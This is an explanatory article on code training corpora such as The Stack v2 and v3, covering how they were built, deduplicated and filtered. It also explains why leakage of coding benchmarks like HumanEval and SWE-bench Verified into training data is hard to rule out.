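# Code training corpora such as The Stack v2, and why benchmark leakage from them is hard to rule out

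## Code corpora, benchmarks and leakage

Language models learn to write computer programs from code that people have already written. In the first and longest stage of training, a developer trains the model on a corpus, a very large collection of text and code. Much of the code comes from GitHub, a website where programmers store and publish their work. The developer later tests the model on benchmarks, fixed sets of programming tasks whose answers a computer can check. Many of those tasks also come from GitHub, and people copy others to it after publication. When a benchmark task or a close copy of it is in the training data, researchers call this leakage, or contamination. The model may then repeat an answer from its training data instead of working one out, and a correct answer scores the same either way.

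Leakage makes a high benchmark score hard to interpret. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 95.0% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from public Python projects, according to DataNorth's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The 500 problems come from a larger benchmark that Jimenez, Yang and colleagues introduced in *SWE-bench* (2023), when the best model they tested solved 1.96% of it. Models clearly became much better at programming in between. Yet OpenAI, which released the 500-problem set, stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives as one reason that gains increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark a model had been exposed to in training. Ganhotra's *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (2026) calls OpenAI's reversal the most visible instance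 of a problem that peer-reviewed work had been pointing out for years.

*Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) compares the problem to two students who both score 92% on an exam, one by reasoning and the other with prior access to the answer key. For most leading models, nobody outside the company can inspect the training data, so outsiders can't check directly whether it included the benchmark's answers.

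### Where the training data comes from

Developers call that first stage pretraining. The model receives the corpus as a series of tokens, short strings such as a common word, a fragment of a rarer one or a bracket, and training adjusts the model's internal numbers to make it better at predicting each next token. Austin, Odena and colleagues, in *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models*, pretrained on 2.97 billion documents, or 2.81 trillion tokens. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, collected Python files from 54 million public projects for Codex, an early OpenAI model for code, and kept 159 gigabytes after filtering. The Stack v2, the best-documented code corpus, is a much larger open collection of the same kind. Later stages of training use smaller, more selective datasets, which can also contain benchmark tasks.

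Code corpora are usually collected by repository. A repository holds a project's files and the history of changes to them, with each change recorded as a commit. To change a project that others maintain, a programmer opens a pull request, a proposal to merge one or more commits, which the maintainers discuss and then accept or decline. Many pull requests respond to an issue, which is a bug report or feature request on the project's page. A corpus contains a snapshot of the repositories from the day of collection, so it holds nothing that programmers wrote afterward.

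A library is code written for other programs to use. Python's standard library, which includes the module `re` for matching text against patterns, comes with the language. Users install other libraries separately, such as NumPy for numerical work, and these have their own authors, repositories and release dates. Any sizable Python corpus will contain a lot of code that uses the standard library, but a separately installed library may appear in many files or almost none. Coverage of a library also depends on the version. *DS-1000* (Lai, Li and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a one-line call to the machine-learning library TensorFlow that works only in newer releases, so a model trained on plenty of old TensorFlow code might still not have been trained on that call.

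### Six benchmarks

HumanEval, which Chen and colleagues published with Codex, consists of 164 short Python tasks with an average of 7.7 tests each. The model receives the first line of a function and a docstring (a description of what the function should do) and has to write the rest. The team wrote the tasks by hand because GitHub already held solutions to problems from many other sources. One of the easiest looks like this, with the second of its two examples left out:

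```python
def incr_list(l: list):
    """Return list with elements incremented by 1.
    >>> incr_list([1, 2, 3])
    [2, 3, 4]
    """
    return [i + 1 for i in l]
```

The last line is Codex's answer, which passed the tests. The dataset also stores a reference solution, which its makers consider correct. For a task this small, the two can hardly differ in more than a variable name.

The usual score is pass@1, the share of tasks that a model solves in a single attempt, as judged by running the tests. It is a special case of pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts passes. To estimate it, Chen and colleagues drew *n* = 200 answers per task, counted the number *c* that passed, and averaged this quantity over all tasks:

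$$1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the probability that *k* answers picked at random from the *n* all fail. With *k* = 1, the whole expression reduces to *c*/*n*. Codex had a pass@1 of 28.8% on HumanEval and about 90% on the list task above. Given 100 attempts per task, it solved 70.2% of the HumanEval tasks.

MBPP ("Mostly Basic Programming Problems") is a similar benchmark. Austin and colleagues had crowdworkers with basic Python knowledge write 974 tasks, each with a short description, three tests and a reference solution. The workers could consult the internet, so some solutions may resemble code that was online before the benchmark existed.

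APPS is harder and openly reuses published problems. *Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2021) describes 10,000 introductory, interview and competition-level problems gathered from contest and practice sites such as Codeforces and Kattis, with half set aside for testing. Chen and colleagues noted that more than ten public repositories already contained solutions to Codeforces problems.

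DS-1000 tests the use of seven Python data science libraries, including NumPy and Pandas. Its 1,000 problems derive from 451 questions on the programming forum Stack Overflow. Lai and colleagues first ran a pilot test on 20 widely copied NumPy exercises. Codex scored 72.5% on the original exercises, 50.8% when the team reworded them, and 23.6% when the team changed the required result without making the exercises harder. The team then altered more than half of the DS-1000 problems.

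SWE-bench tests models on whole projects rather than single functions. Jimenez and colleagues started from about 90,000 pull requests in 12 popular Python repositories and kept the 2,294 that had resolved an issue, changed the project's tests, and made at least one failing test pass. The model receives the issue text and the code as it stood before the fix, but not the tests, and must produce a patch (a set of edits). The reference solution is the original human fix.

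SWE-bench Verified is a 500-task subset of SWE-bench. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 software developers screened 1,699 SWE-bench tasks and threw out those with vague descriptions or unfair tests. It also warns that the tasks were probably already in the training data of models pretrained on internet text.

The screening missed some flawed tasks, which makes the 95% score harder to explain. In 2026 OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 tasks and judged 59.4% of them, about 82, to be extremely difficult or impossible to pass because of faulty tests or descriptions. A model that scores 95% on all 500 fails only 25, so it must have passed at least 57 of those 82. The reviewers may have been too harsh, or newer models may be better at guessing what hidden tests require, but leakage would also explain the result. The research group Epoch AI, on its page *SWE-bench Verified*,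 now labels the benchmark "Flawed". OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro, but its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken too.

### Four degrees of prior exposure

"The model has seen the benchmark" can mean several things, and one small task from SWE-bench Verified, django__django-11099, can distinguish them. Django, a Python library for building websites, checked usernames with the pattern `^[\w.@+-]+$`. In Python patterns, `$` matches at the end of a text but also just before a line break that ends the text, so Django accepted usernames ending in a line break. The reference solution replaces `$` in two places with `\Z`, which matches only at the very end.

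If a corpus contains a copy of the benchmark, or the original issue together with its pull request, the training data includes both the bug report and the fix. The model can then pass by recalling the fix. For this task, OpenAI got Google's Gemini 3 Flash to output the fix from little more than the label.

**A reworded or renamed copy is in the corpus.** Someone may have turned the Django bug into an exercise with a new description and new variable names but the same bug and fix. This is leakage, just as an exact copy would be. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) calls such texts semantic duplicates and reports that training on them can raise scores about as much as training on exact copies.

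There is less agreement on how much a task can be reworded and still count as a copy. *TRACER* (Di, Huang and Zhang, 2026) grades pairs of tasks by content. "Return the maximum element" and "find the largest number" are functionally identical, a task that also asks for the position of the maximum is nearly identical, and two tasks with different goals but the same core method have shared logic. Trivial tasks are left out of the count because they are so common in tutorials that a match means little. Angulo and colleagues instead look at origin, and count a text as a leak only if withholding the benchmark would have kept it out of the corpus. By that test, a textbook exercise that was written independently and happens to match a benchmark task is not a leak, though it still overlaps in content. The model benefits equally whether the match was leaked or coincidental, which seems a good reason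 to judge by content when the question is what a score shows.

**The corpus contains the repository the benchmark item was made from.** In this case, the training data includes Django's code but neither the bug report nor the pull request. Researchers disagree about whether this should count as leakage, and the date of the snapshot matters a good deal. A snapshot from before the fix contains the faulty line, which the model receives with the task anyway. A snapshot from after the fix contains the corrected line, though it is one line in a very large project.

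Jimenez and colleagues compared success rates on tasks from before and after the start of 2023 and found little difference for most models (Claude 2 solved 4.87% of the older tasks and 4.23% of the newer ones). They concluded that models were unlikely to "cheat" by producing a more recent version of the code. GPT-4 was the exception. It solved 1.96% of the older tasks and none of the newer ones, though it was tested on only a quarter of the benchmark. With scores this low, the comparison could easily have missed an effect that matters for stronger models.

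Later evidence suggests the opposite. In another Django task, the hidden tests require a parameter named `edit_only`, which the issue does not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 solved the task, and its written reasoning included a reference to Django adding such a parameter around version 4.1. OpenAI attributes this to knowledge of Django release notes that postdate the code in the task.

The best approach is probably that of Angulo and colleagues, who argue that prior access is contamination only when it lets a system reach the score by means other than the ability the score is supposed to measure. Knowing Django well is part of the job if the claim is that a model can maintain Django, but it undermines a claim that the model can repair code it has never seen. Having the corrected line in the training data is hard to defend under either claim.

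**Only the library that the item uses is in the corpus.** The Django fix depends on Python's `re` module. A corpus might contain thousands of programs that use `re`, and an explanation of `$` and `\Z`, but nothing from Django. If a model trained on this corpus fixes the bug, it has applied general knowledge of Python to a new case, as a human programmer would, so this library exposure is not leakage.

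The repository and the library are easy to tell apart in this example because `re` and Django are separate software. They are also easy to tell apart in DS-1000, which takes its problems from a forum rather than from the libraries. But each of the 12 SWE-bench repositories is the source code of a popular library. A developer who wants a model to be useful to people who build websites with Django has good reason to train it on Django's source code, which is in the same repository that SWE-bench's Django problems came from.

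### Why absence is harder to prove than presence

One distinctive match is enough to show that a benchmark item was in the corpus, although finding no match doesn't show that it was absent. For example, finding the Django bug report next to its fix would prove that both were in the corpus, but not that the model learned anything from them. A line as generic as `return [i + 1 for i in l]` could appear on GitHub independently of HumanEval, so finding it there isn't evidence of leakage.

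A failed search is much weaker evidence, because it covers only the places and wording searched. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) reports an exact-text search of three large collections, mostly of web pages, that found relatively little leakage of HumanEval. *On Leakage of Code Generation Evaluation Datasets* (Matton, Sherborne and colleagues, 2024) reports a search of public GitHub repositories that found every HumanEval task at least 43 times. The results differ because the two teams searched different places, and a model may well have trained on both.

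Differences in wording also make leakage hard to rule out. A researcher with the complete corpus can show that a particular string does not occur in it, but leakage includes every renamed, translated or paraphrased version of a task, and nobody can list them all. Similar wording is a poor guide to whether two tasks are the same. Matton and colleagues point out that renaming a variable does not change a program's meaning, while "return true if string is float" and "return true if string is verb" differ by one word but require entirely different programs.

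A search that finds no leaked copies still lowers the probability that a task leaked. If someone thinks the chance of leakage is one in two, and their search would catch half of all leaked copies, finding nothing should lower their estimate to one in three. Repeating the same search would not lower it further, because it would miss the same copies. Only a different kind of search could, and it would also miss some copies.

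Benchmarks can also leak into training data without being in the pretraining corpus. Matton and colleagues describe how outside testers send benchmark tasks to a commercial model, and the developer may later train on samples of that traffic. When the developer keeps the training data secret, outsiders can only query the model. Angulo and colleagues conclude that querying a closed model cannot verify that its training data was free of a benchmark, and that a truthful report of its score must often list leakage as "unknown".

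## How The Stack v2 was built and what it contains

BigCode built The Stack v2 to train StarCoder2, a family of code models with 3, 7 and 15 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). BigCode is an open research project led by the software company ServiceNow and Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets. Newer models are far more capable than StarCoder2, but few developers have described their training data as fully as Lozhkov, Li and colleagues did in *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024). Nvidia and JetBrains have also trained models on versions of The Stack, according to *Fresh Data for Coding Models*.

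Kocetkov, Li and colleagues (2022) introduced the first version in *The Stack*. The team took 220.92 million repository names from GH Archive, a public log of activity on GitHub. It could still reach 137.36 million of the repositories and downloaded 51.76 billion files from them, according to Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for The Stack*. About a tenth of the files were distinct, and these came to 92 terabytes (TB). ServiceNow's *BigCode collaboration introduces The Stack* gives the size after each later step: 28 TB after selecting file types, 3 TB after keeping only code under permissive licenses, and 1.5 TB after removing near-duplicates. A permissive license lets others copy, change and redistribute code with few conditions. Most repositories have no license, and version 1 left those out.

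### One snapshot of each repository

BigCode took the code for The Stack v2 from Software Heritage, a non-profit archive of public source code from GitHub and elsewhere. It used the archive's graph dataset of September 6, 2023, which links files to folders, commits and repositories. Software Heritage derives each file's identifier from the file's contents, so identical files share one identifier and the archive stores them once.

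The team took the most recently archived version of every GitHub repository from this graph and kept only the latest commit on the main branch, so the source code in The Stack v2 has no commit history. For example, in 2019 Django merged its fix to a pattern that accepted usernames ending in a line break, so a 2023 copy of Django contains only the corrected pattern. It normally also contains the tests that came with the fix, which SWE-bench withholds from the model.

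The source code in The Stack v2 dates from September 6, 2023 at the latest, and some copies are older because Software Heritage revisits repositories only from time to time. SWE-bench came out in October 2023, so that source code can't include a copy of the finished benchmark, though it can include the projects the benchmark draws on.

BigCode next sorted the files by license. GH Archive listed a license for only about 3% of the repositories. For the rest, BigCode ran ScanCode, a license detection tool, on files with names like LICENSE or README, and applied any license it found to everything in the same folder and its subfolders. A file counted as permissive if all the licenses that covered it were permissive, and as unlicensed if ScanCode found none. BigCode kept both groups and excluded files under commercial licenses and under copyleft licenses, which require anyone who distributes a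 modified version to use the same license. Pylint, a code checker and one of the 12 SWE-bench projects, has a copyleft license, so its code should be missing from the dataset unless someone copied it into a project with a different license.

Keeping unlicensed files was the main change from version 1. This probably matters for leakage, since people who upload homework or solutions to practice problems often don't add a license.

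### Removing near-duplicates

GitHub has many files that differ by only a few words. BigCode's blog post *Large-scale Near-deduplication Behind BigCode* (2023) lists possible benchmark contamination among the problems with duplication. BigCode finds these files with a common method, which OpenAI also used for GPT-3, as Made of Bugs' *Finding near-duplicates with Jaccard similarity and MinHash* notes.

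The method first breaks each file into shingles, which are overlapping runs of consecutive tokens. BigCode used runs of five. (These tokens are roughly words, not the fragments that a language model processes.) The Jaccard similarity of two files with shingle sets *A* and *B* is the number of shingles they share, divided by the number that occur in either:

$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

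For example, the HumanEval answer `return [i + 1 for i in l]` has seven tokens if only words and numbers count as tokens. These form three shingles: "return i 1 for i", "i 1 for i in" and "1 for i in l". Renaming the list from `l` to `nums` changes only the last shingle, so the two versions share two shingles out of four and their similarity is 0.5. Renaming `i` to `x` changes all three shingles and reduces the similarity to 0, although the program still does the same thing.

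BigCode's threshold was 0.7. Longer files can absorb a few edits before they fall below it, but not many. Changing one token in the middle of a file replaces five shingles, so with *N* distinct shingles and *k* scattered changes the similarity is

$$J=\frac{N-5k}{N+5k}$$

In a file with 100 shingles, changing three words lowers its Jaccard similarity to the original to 0.74, and changing four lowers it to 0.67. If about one word in 28 is changed, evenly spread, the file no longer counts as a near-duplicate.

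Storing and comparing full shingle sets for billions of files would be far too slow, so the team used MinHash, a method by Andrei Broder that replaces each set with a short signature. A hash function turns every shingle into a number that looks random, and the method keeps only the smallest number for each file. Each distinct shingle in two files' combined set is equally likely to have the smallest number, and the files have the same minimum exactly when that shingle occurs in both. The chance that their minimums match is therefore their Jaccard similarity. Elastic explains that a file's signature combines the minimums from many hash functions. The share of positions at which two signatures agree estimates the similarity. The Stack's first and third versions used 256 hash functions, giving a standard error of about 0.03 for files near the threshold.

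Comparing signatures is fast, but 3 billion files still make about 4.5 quintillion pairs. Locality-sensitive hashing avoids most of these comparisons. It cuts each signature into bands, and two files land in the same bucket if they agree on every number in at least one band. With 25 bands of 10 numbers, for example, the chance of that is

$$1-(1-J^{10})^{25}$$

The probability that two files share a bucket is 2% at a similarity of 0.5, 14% at 0.6, 51% at 0.7 and 94% at 0.8. Because it rises gradually around the threshold, some pairs above the threshold never share a bucket, and some pairs below it do. For version 1, BigCode then computed the similarities within each group of candidates and applied a stricter threshold of 0.85 to remove false matches. Lozhkov and colleagues describe no such check for version 2, where files in the same bucket counted as duplicates.

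The team kept one file from each group. It preferred files from repositories with more stars (users' bookmarks) and forks (users' copies of a repository), and broke ties by the latest commit date. For example, if a little-known website project contained an old copy of a large Django file, the team would usually keep the version from Django's own repository instead.

All of this deduplication compares whole files. If a hundred people each paste the same HumanEval solution into a long file of their own, all hundred files can stay in the corpus because they have little else in common. Near-duplicate removal reduces the number of complete copies of a benchmark, but it always leaves one.

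### Filters, redaction and opt-outs

The paper describes the quality filters before near-duplicate removal, but the pipeline removed near-duplicates first. Lozhkov gave this order when another user asked about the filters in shawn0wang's forum thread *what different between the-stack-v2-train-full-ids and the-stack-v2-dedup*. So when a filter rejected the file kept from a group of near-duplicates, none of the other copies could replace it.

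The filters removed files that looked like data or machine output:

- files with more than 100,000 lines
- files with an average line length above 100 characters, or any line above 1,000, with a looser limit for formats such as HTML and JSON
- files with a phrase like "automatically generated" in the first five lines
- files in which fewer than a quarter of the characters are letters
- files with long stretches of encoded data, such as an image written out as letters and digits

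JSON files, a common format for benchmarks, were also limited to 512 lines. With one task per line, a JSON file of HumanEval's 164 tasks would pass this filter, but a file of MBPP's 974 tasks would not.

Fifteen volunteers inspected samples of about 1,000 file types and excluded 130, which reduced the number of languages from 658 to 619. The team then scanned for malware and removed files that matched text from HumanEval and a few other benchmarks. It also sampled down the largest languages and data formats, cutting Java from 480 GB to 200 GB and JSON to 8 GB. Because of this sampling, a file can be in the deduplicated release and pass every filter but still not be in the training data.

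BigCode used StarPII, a model that detects personal information, to find names, email addresses, passwords, keys and IP addresses in the code, and then redacted them. Developers could also ask to have their work left out. By the deadline in November 2023, 91 users and organizations had done so, which removed 1,561 repositories but only 22,066 files.

For training, the team joined all the files of a repository in random order into one long text. Half the time, it also included the repository's name and the file paths. A solution and its tests could therefore appear close together even if they were in separate files.

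### Several datasets under one name

"The Stack v2" can mean any of these:

| Release | Contents | Size | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| `the-stack-v2` | Latest main-branch commit of each repository | 67.5 TB | not stated |
| `the-stack-v2-dedup` | The same without near-duplicates | 32.1 TB | not stated |
| `the-stack-v2-train-full` | Filtered and sampled code in 619 languages | about 2 TB | 775 billion |
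| `the-stack-v2-train-smol` | 17 widely used languages, plus documentation and configuration files | not stated | 526 billion |
| `the-stack-v2-train-extras` | Supplementary sources, such as pull requests, notebooks and documentation | not stated | 138 billion |

BigCode trained the 15-billion-parameter model on `train-full` and all the extras, 913 billion tokens in total. It trained the two smaller models on `train-smol` with most or all of the extras. The paper gives their totals as 622 and 659 billion tokens, but its rows add up to 612 and 663 billion.

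Published figures for the same data often disagree, mostly because they count different things. ServiceNow's *Announcing StarCoder2 and The Stack v2, a BigCode collaboration* gives "67.5TB" and "approximately 900 billion training tokens" in the same sentence. The first is the raw code before filtering, and the second is the finished training set, including the extras. A table by Lozhkov and colleagues puts the training code at 1.92 TB, but it covers only 32 popular languages. A user in the forum thread added up BigCode's statistics for every language and got 2.39 TB.

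The hardest figure to explain comes from a later Hugging Face comparison of the three versions, which lists version 2's training set at 2.0 TB and about 550 billion tokens. The paper gives 775 billion. The comparison may have used a different tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens), which would give a different count for the same text, but it doesn't name one. Or the figure may refer to `train-smol`, which has 526 billion tokens. The paper's number is safer to use because the paper names its tokenizer.

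The published sizes for version 1 also conflict. BigCode's *Datasets* page lists releases 1.0 and 1.1 as 3 TB and 6 TB after near-deduplication, while Hugging Face's card lists 1.5 TB and 3 TB. ServiceNow's account of the steps supports the smaller figures, so the larger ones must be the sizes before near-deduplication.

Other groups have also made filtered copies. For example, Common Pile's *Stack V2* contains only code from openly licensed repositories. If a developer reports training on "The Stack v2" without naming the release, readers learn little about which files the model received.

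### The extra sources behind StarCoder2

The extra data makes up only 15% of the largest training set, but much of it resembles benchmark tasks far more closely than ordinary code does.

| Source | Tokens (billions) |
|---|---|
| Notebooks (Jupyter and Kaggle) | 32.7 |
| Research preprints | 30.3 |
| Pull requests | 19.5 |
| OpenWebMath (mathematical web pages) | 14.4 |
| Issues | 11.1 |
| Stack Overflow | 10.3 |
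| Wikipedia | 6.1 |
| Intermediate representations | 6.0 |
| Small datasets for math and coding | 5.8 |
| Documentation | 1.6 |

Pull requests supply some of the development history that the source code lacks. BigCode started with about 300 million, removed those made by bots and those that nobody had approved or merged, and ended up with 3.3 million. It turned each one into a text that gives the title and description, then the affected code before the change, then the changes and the reviewers' comments. This layout is nearly the same as a SWE-bench task followed by its reference solution.

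The chance that any particular SWE-bench fix is among these pull requests is small, however. To keep the sample varied, the team kept only 100 pull requests from any repository that had more than 1,000 left after filtering. If 5,000 of a project's pull requests passed the filters, each had a 1 in 50 chance of being kept. SWE-bench takes its tasks from large, busy projects, so this rule probably excluded most of the benchmark's reference solutions, though it wasn't designed to.

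The team processed the issues separately, dropping very short messages and bot comments and replacing usernames with numbers. The corpus could include an issue without the pull request that resolved it, so a model could be trained on the bug report but not the fix.

Notebooks are documents that mix code, explanation and results, and people often use them for coursework and data analysis. The team extracted them from Software Heritage and from Kaggle, a site for data science competitions. Copying is common on Kaggle, and removing near-duplicates cut the 3.6 million Kaggle notebooks to 580,000. The documentation includes manuals for popular libraries and 3,541 free programming books.

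The Stack Overflow data consists of about 11 million questions with their answers, as of September 2023. DS-1000 draws on the same site, so the data may well include the originals of many of its problems, along with people's answers.

The intermediate representations pair programs with the lower-level code that a compiler makes from them. BigCode wanted these pairs to help models with rarer languages. It needed programs that would compile on their own, so it took about 4 million accepted solutions to programming word problems. This part of the dataset is therefore a large collection of solved contest problems, which readers couldn't tell from its heading.

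The last group has the name LHQ, short for "Leandro's High-Quality dataset", and some of it comes straight from benchmarks:

- the training half of APPS, with one solution per problem, and more than 13,000 examples from a similar dataset, Code Contest
- the training part of GSM8K, a benchmark of school math word problems, and 110,000 further examples with alternative ways of reasoning through its questions
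- Rosetta Code, a collection of over 1,100 everyday programming tasks with solutions in many languages
- more than 200,000 functions that another team had translated from Python into Lua, Racket and OCaml and checked with tests
- over 110 million short questions and answers from DeepMind Mathematics
- proof steps for two proof checkers, with more than 3,000 from mathlib, the main mathematical library for Lean, and more than 250,000 for Isabelle

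Training on the training half of a benchmark is legitimate and doesn't leak the test half. But it gives the model practice with the same style of problem, so StarCoder2's score on APPS doesn't measure how it handles an unfamiliar format. The other contest data is more worrying because BigCode didn't check LHQ for benchmark items, so any problem in both Code Contest and the test half of APPS would have stayed in the training data. Anyone who tests StarCoder2 on theorems from mathlib should also assume it has trained on some mathlib proofs.

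BigCode trained its 3-billion-parameter model for 4.98 passes, or epochs, over all of this data, its 7-billion model for 5.31 and its 15-billion model for 4.49, before a final 200 billion tokens of training on longer texts. (The paper elsewhere gives five epochs as the upper limit.) A benchmark item that occurs once in the corpus was therefore used in training about four or five times. Sabr Research's *Deduplication at Scale* cites work by Nicholas Carlini and others showing that the more copies of a passage the training data contains, the more likely a model is to reproduce it. That work concerned copies within a dataset, but repeated epochs presumably have a similar effect.

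### Checking a corpus that comes as identifiers

BigCode first released The Stack v2 as lists of identifiers with repository names and file paths, but without the text of the files. These lists are enough to check whether the dataset includes Django's repository, or to compute the identifier of a known benchmark file and search for it. But changing a single character in a file changes its identifier, so searching by identifier finds only exact copies of whole files. Finding a HumanEval task inside a longer file requires the text.

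Chinglin, a user who wanted to download the data in bulk, found that the list only allowed fetching files one at a time from Software Heritage's storage. Hugging Face's *Terms of Use for The Stack v2* require an agreement with Software Heritage and the French research institute Inria for bulk downloads. This makes a full search impractical for most people who might want to check one benchmark.

The files available from Software Heritage differ slightly from the text StarCoder2 was trained on. Software Heritage has the originals, while BigCode trained on versions with personal information removed, as its team confirmed in a discussion on Hugging Face. BigCode also continues to remove repositories from the list when their owners ask, and the terms require users to update to the newest version. A search today could therefore miss a file that was there in early 2024, when the models were trained.

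BigCode has since created a separate collection on Hugging Face for the training text. Hugging Face's *The Stack v2 Training Data* lists `train-full` and `train-smol`, each as whole repositories and as single files. This text is much better to search than the identifiers, but it covers only the source code.

BigCode published an official set of the extras, *starcoder2data-extras*, at least ten months after the paper. Before that, Chinglin had asked where they were in *Where is the-stack-v2-train-extras*, and a reply linked only to an unofficial copy of the documentation. Users of the official set have since asked where to find the pull requests and notebooks, and one reports that the LHQ part contains only DeepMind Mathematics, with none of the code or proof data. If that is right, the material most like a benchmark is also the hardest to inspect, even in a well-documented corpus.

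### The Stack v3

In 2026 Hugging Face released *The Stack v3*, which solves the access problem by including the text of the files, so there is no separate archive to query. The team crawled GitHub directly and finished on August 7, 2025, so this version has about two more years of code than The Stack v2. Like The Stack v2, it contains one snapshot of each repository's default branch, without history.

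The full corpus contains 113.7 TB of code from 224 million repositories. The storage page shows 53 TB, presumably because the files are compressed. After near-duplicate removal and filtering, the training version has 15.9 TB from 173 million repositories and about 4.9 trillion tokens. That is more than six times the 775 billion tokens of source code in version 2, although the two counts may come from different tokenizers.

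Part of the growth may come from fixing a bug. *Fresh Data for Coding Models* reports that the team discovered, while building version 3, that a bug had made version 2 discard more files than intended. Hugging Face's dataset cards don't mention a bug, but they list a change consistent with one. Version 3 checks each candidate pair against its estimated similarity, which Hugging Face says leaves "no false positives". That claim is a little too strong, because the estimate has an error of its own. Files can also end up in one group through a chain, where the first resembles the second and the second resembles the third, but the first and third are less alike.

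It is hard to tell how many files the bug removed. Near-duplicate removal kept 48% of version 2 by size and 87% of version 3, and the bug probably accounts for some of the difference. But the new crawl also skipped forks with fewer than five stars, and many duplicates come from forks. Version 1's pipeline did check candidate duplicates, and it still kept only 45%. Nobody seems to have published a measurement of the bug's effect.

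Version 3 has no issues, pull requests, Stack Overflow data or other supplementary data. It therefore lacks texts in which a bug report comes right before its fix, unless someone has saved one as a file in a repository. However, its later crawl date raises the risk of leakage. SWE-bench had been public for 22 months when the crawl ended, so people had had time to upload copies of its tasks, solutions and model outputs. Hugging Face also does not list removing benchmark items among the processing steps for version 3, so developers who train on the released data would have to remove them themselves.

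The full corpus is much easier to investigate than version 2. For each distinct file, it lists every repository in the corpus with an identical copy and identifies the file's group of near-duplicates. A researcher who finds one copy of a benchmark can immediately find the other copies and near-duplicates. But 28.3 billion of the 43.9 billion file entries are placeholders for files whose text isn't included, because they were binary, larger than 5 megabytes or in no recognizable language. A benchmark distributed as a compressed file would appear only as a placeholder.

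The crawl may also have missed some newer repositories altogether. Hugging Face compiled its list of repositories from GH Archive and a Software Heritage snapshot of May 18, 2025, so a repository created between May and August of that year, after the snapshot, could be listed only if it appeared in GH Archive. Vargas and Nesbit (2026), in *How much should you trust your OSS data*, estimate that GH Archive has captured only about half of GitHub's activity since 2025.

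## Measuring how much of each programming language a corpus holds

The measured amount of Haskell in a corpus depends on which files are classified as Haskell, what is counted, and when during processing the count takes place.

### Giving each file a language

According to Lozhkov and colleagues, the first version of The Stack used file extensions to determine each file's language. This works for Haskell's `.hs` but not for extensions that several languages share. A file ending in `.v` may contain Coq (a language for proofs that a computer can check), Verilog (a language for describing electronic circuits), or V (a general-purpose programming language).

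*LLEMMA* (Azerbayev, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) reports that several languages, including Coq, were barely present in The Stack or consisted largely of the wrong kind of file. The team, which was collecting code for a mathematical language model, downloaded these languages again from GitHub. Coq and Verilog both use the extension `.v`. The team kept a `.v` file as Coq if it contained a word like "Theorem" or "Qed", and rejected it if it contained a word typical of Verilog, like "endmodule" or "wire". This rule would reject a Coq proof that mentions a wire, as a proof about a circuit may well do. The team's published rule for MATLAB looks like a mistake, because it keeps `.m` files that contain words like "#import" and "implementation", which are typical of Objective-C, another language that uses `.m`.

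Versions 2 and 3 of The Stack use go-enry, a program based on the tool GitHub uses to label code. It can look at a file's contents when the name and extension fit several languages. That should separate most Coq from most Verilog, though a short file may contain nothing distinctive. The volunteers who inspected file types for version 2 rejected a group of `.cs` files that go-enry had labeled as Smalltalk. Many were probably C#, a much more common language that also uses `.cs`. The volunteers checked only file types with over 1,000 files that also made up more than 0.5% of their language, so errors in rarer types remained.

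Sometimes go-enry detects no language in a file. Hugging Face reports that this happened to 14.8 billion files in The Stack v3, nearly half of the 30.4 billion that the crawl captured as text, and the company left their contents out of the corpus. Many are data files or converted PDFs, but some are in specialized formats, and files in a programming language too new for go-enry would also be among them. Per-language statistics would then show none of that language, even if thousands of repositories used it. The corpus does record where each of these files was, so a researcher can fetch them from GitHub.

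### Bytes, files, tokens and repositories

Lozhkov and colleagues give sizes and file counts for 32 popular languages in The Stack v2. These are seven of them, first after near-duplicate removal and then in `train-full`, the training set for the 15-billion-parameter model:

| Language | Deduplicated, GB | Deduplicated, million files | Training, GB | Training, million files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
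| HTML | 2,419.87 | 90.23 | 99.09 | 5.23 |
| JavaScript | 1,115.42 | 108.87 | 199.99 | 66.91 |
| Java | 548.00 | 154.28 | 199.68 | 62.27 |
| SQL | 281.45 | 5.29 | 35.75 | 4.52 |
| Markdown | 281.04 | 82.78 | 244.17 | 81.42 |
| Python | 233.29 | 56.93 | 191.61 | 56.19 |
| Haskell | 5.11 | 1.25 | 4.17 | 1.23 |

In the deduplicated data, HTML ranks first of the 32 languages by size but third by number of files, behind Java and JavaScript. In the training set, it drops to ninth by size. BigCode kept an HTML file only if it had at least 100 characters of visible text and this text made up at least a fifth of the file. BigCode then cut the remaining HTML to about 100 GB because it expected Markdown to contain more documentation about code. JavaScript and Java are almost equal in size in the training set because BigCode reduced both to 200 GB.

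Filtering removed 87% of SQL's bytes but only 15% of its files. A small number of enormous files, presumably database dumps, made up most of the original volume, so a file count would show little of the reduction.

A language's share is even less stable than its size. Python lost 18% of its bytes between the two stages, yet its share of the 32 languages rose from 3.6% to 10% because HTML and others lost far more. Shares also depend on which total is used. The 32 languages total about 6.5 TB, a fifth of the deduplicated release, and much of the rest is probably in data formats such as JSON and XML. In that release, Haskell makes up 0.08% of the 32 languages but 0.016% of the whole.

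Token counts come closest to measuring what a model trains on, but they depend on the tokenizer. BigCode built its tokenizer from a sample of The Stack v1, where popular languages dominate, so it probably splits code in rare languages into more tokens per byte. 4.17 GB of Haskell comes to roughly 1.4 billion tokens at the whole training set's average of about three bytes per token.

Repositories are easy to count without downloading any code, and researchers often use these counts to estimate the mix of languages in a model's training data when that data is secret. *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?* (Giagnorio, Martin-Lopez and Bavota, 2026) reports 21.5 million public GitHub repositories for Python and 155,000 for Haskell, a ratio of 139 to 1. In BigCode's training set, the ratio is 46 to 1, whether measured in bytes or files. The two sources differ in dates and license rules, but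 a likely reason for the gap is that many Python repositories are tiny.

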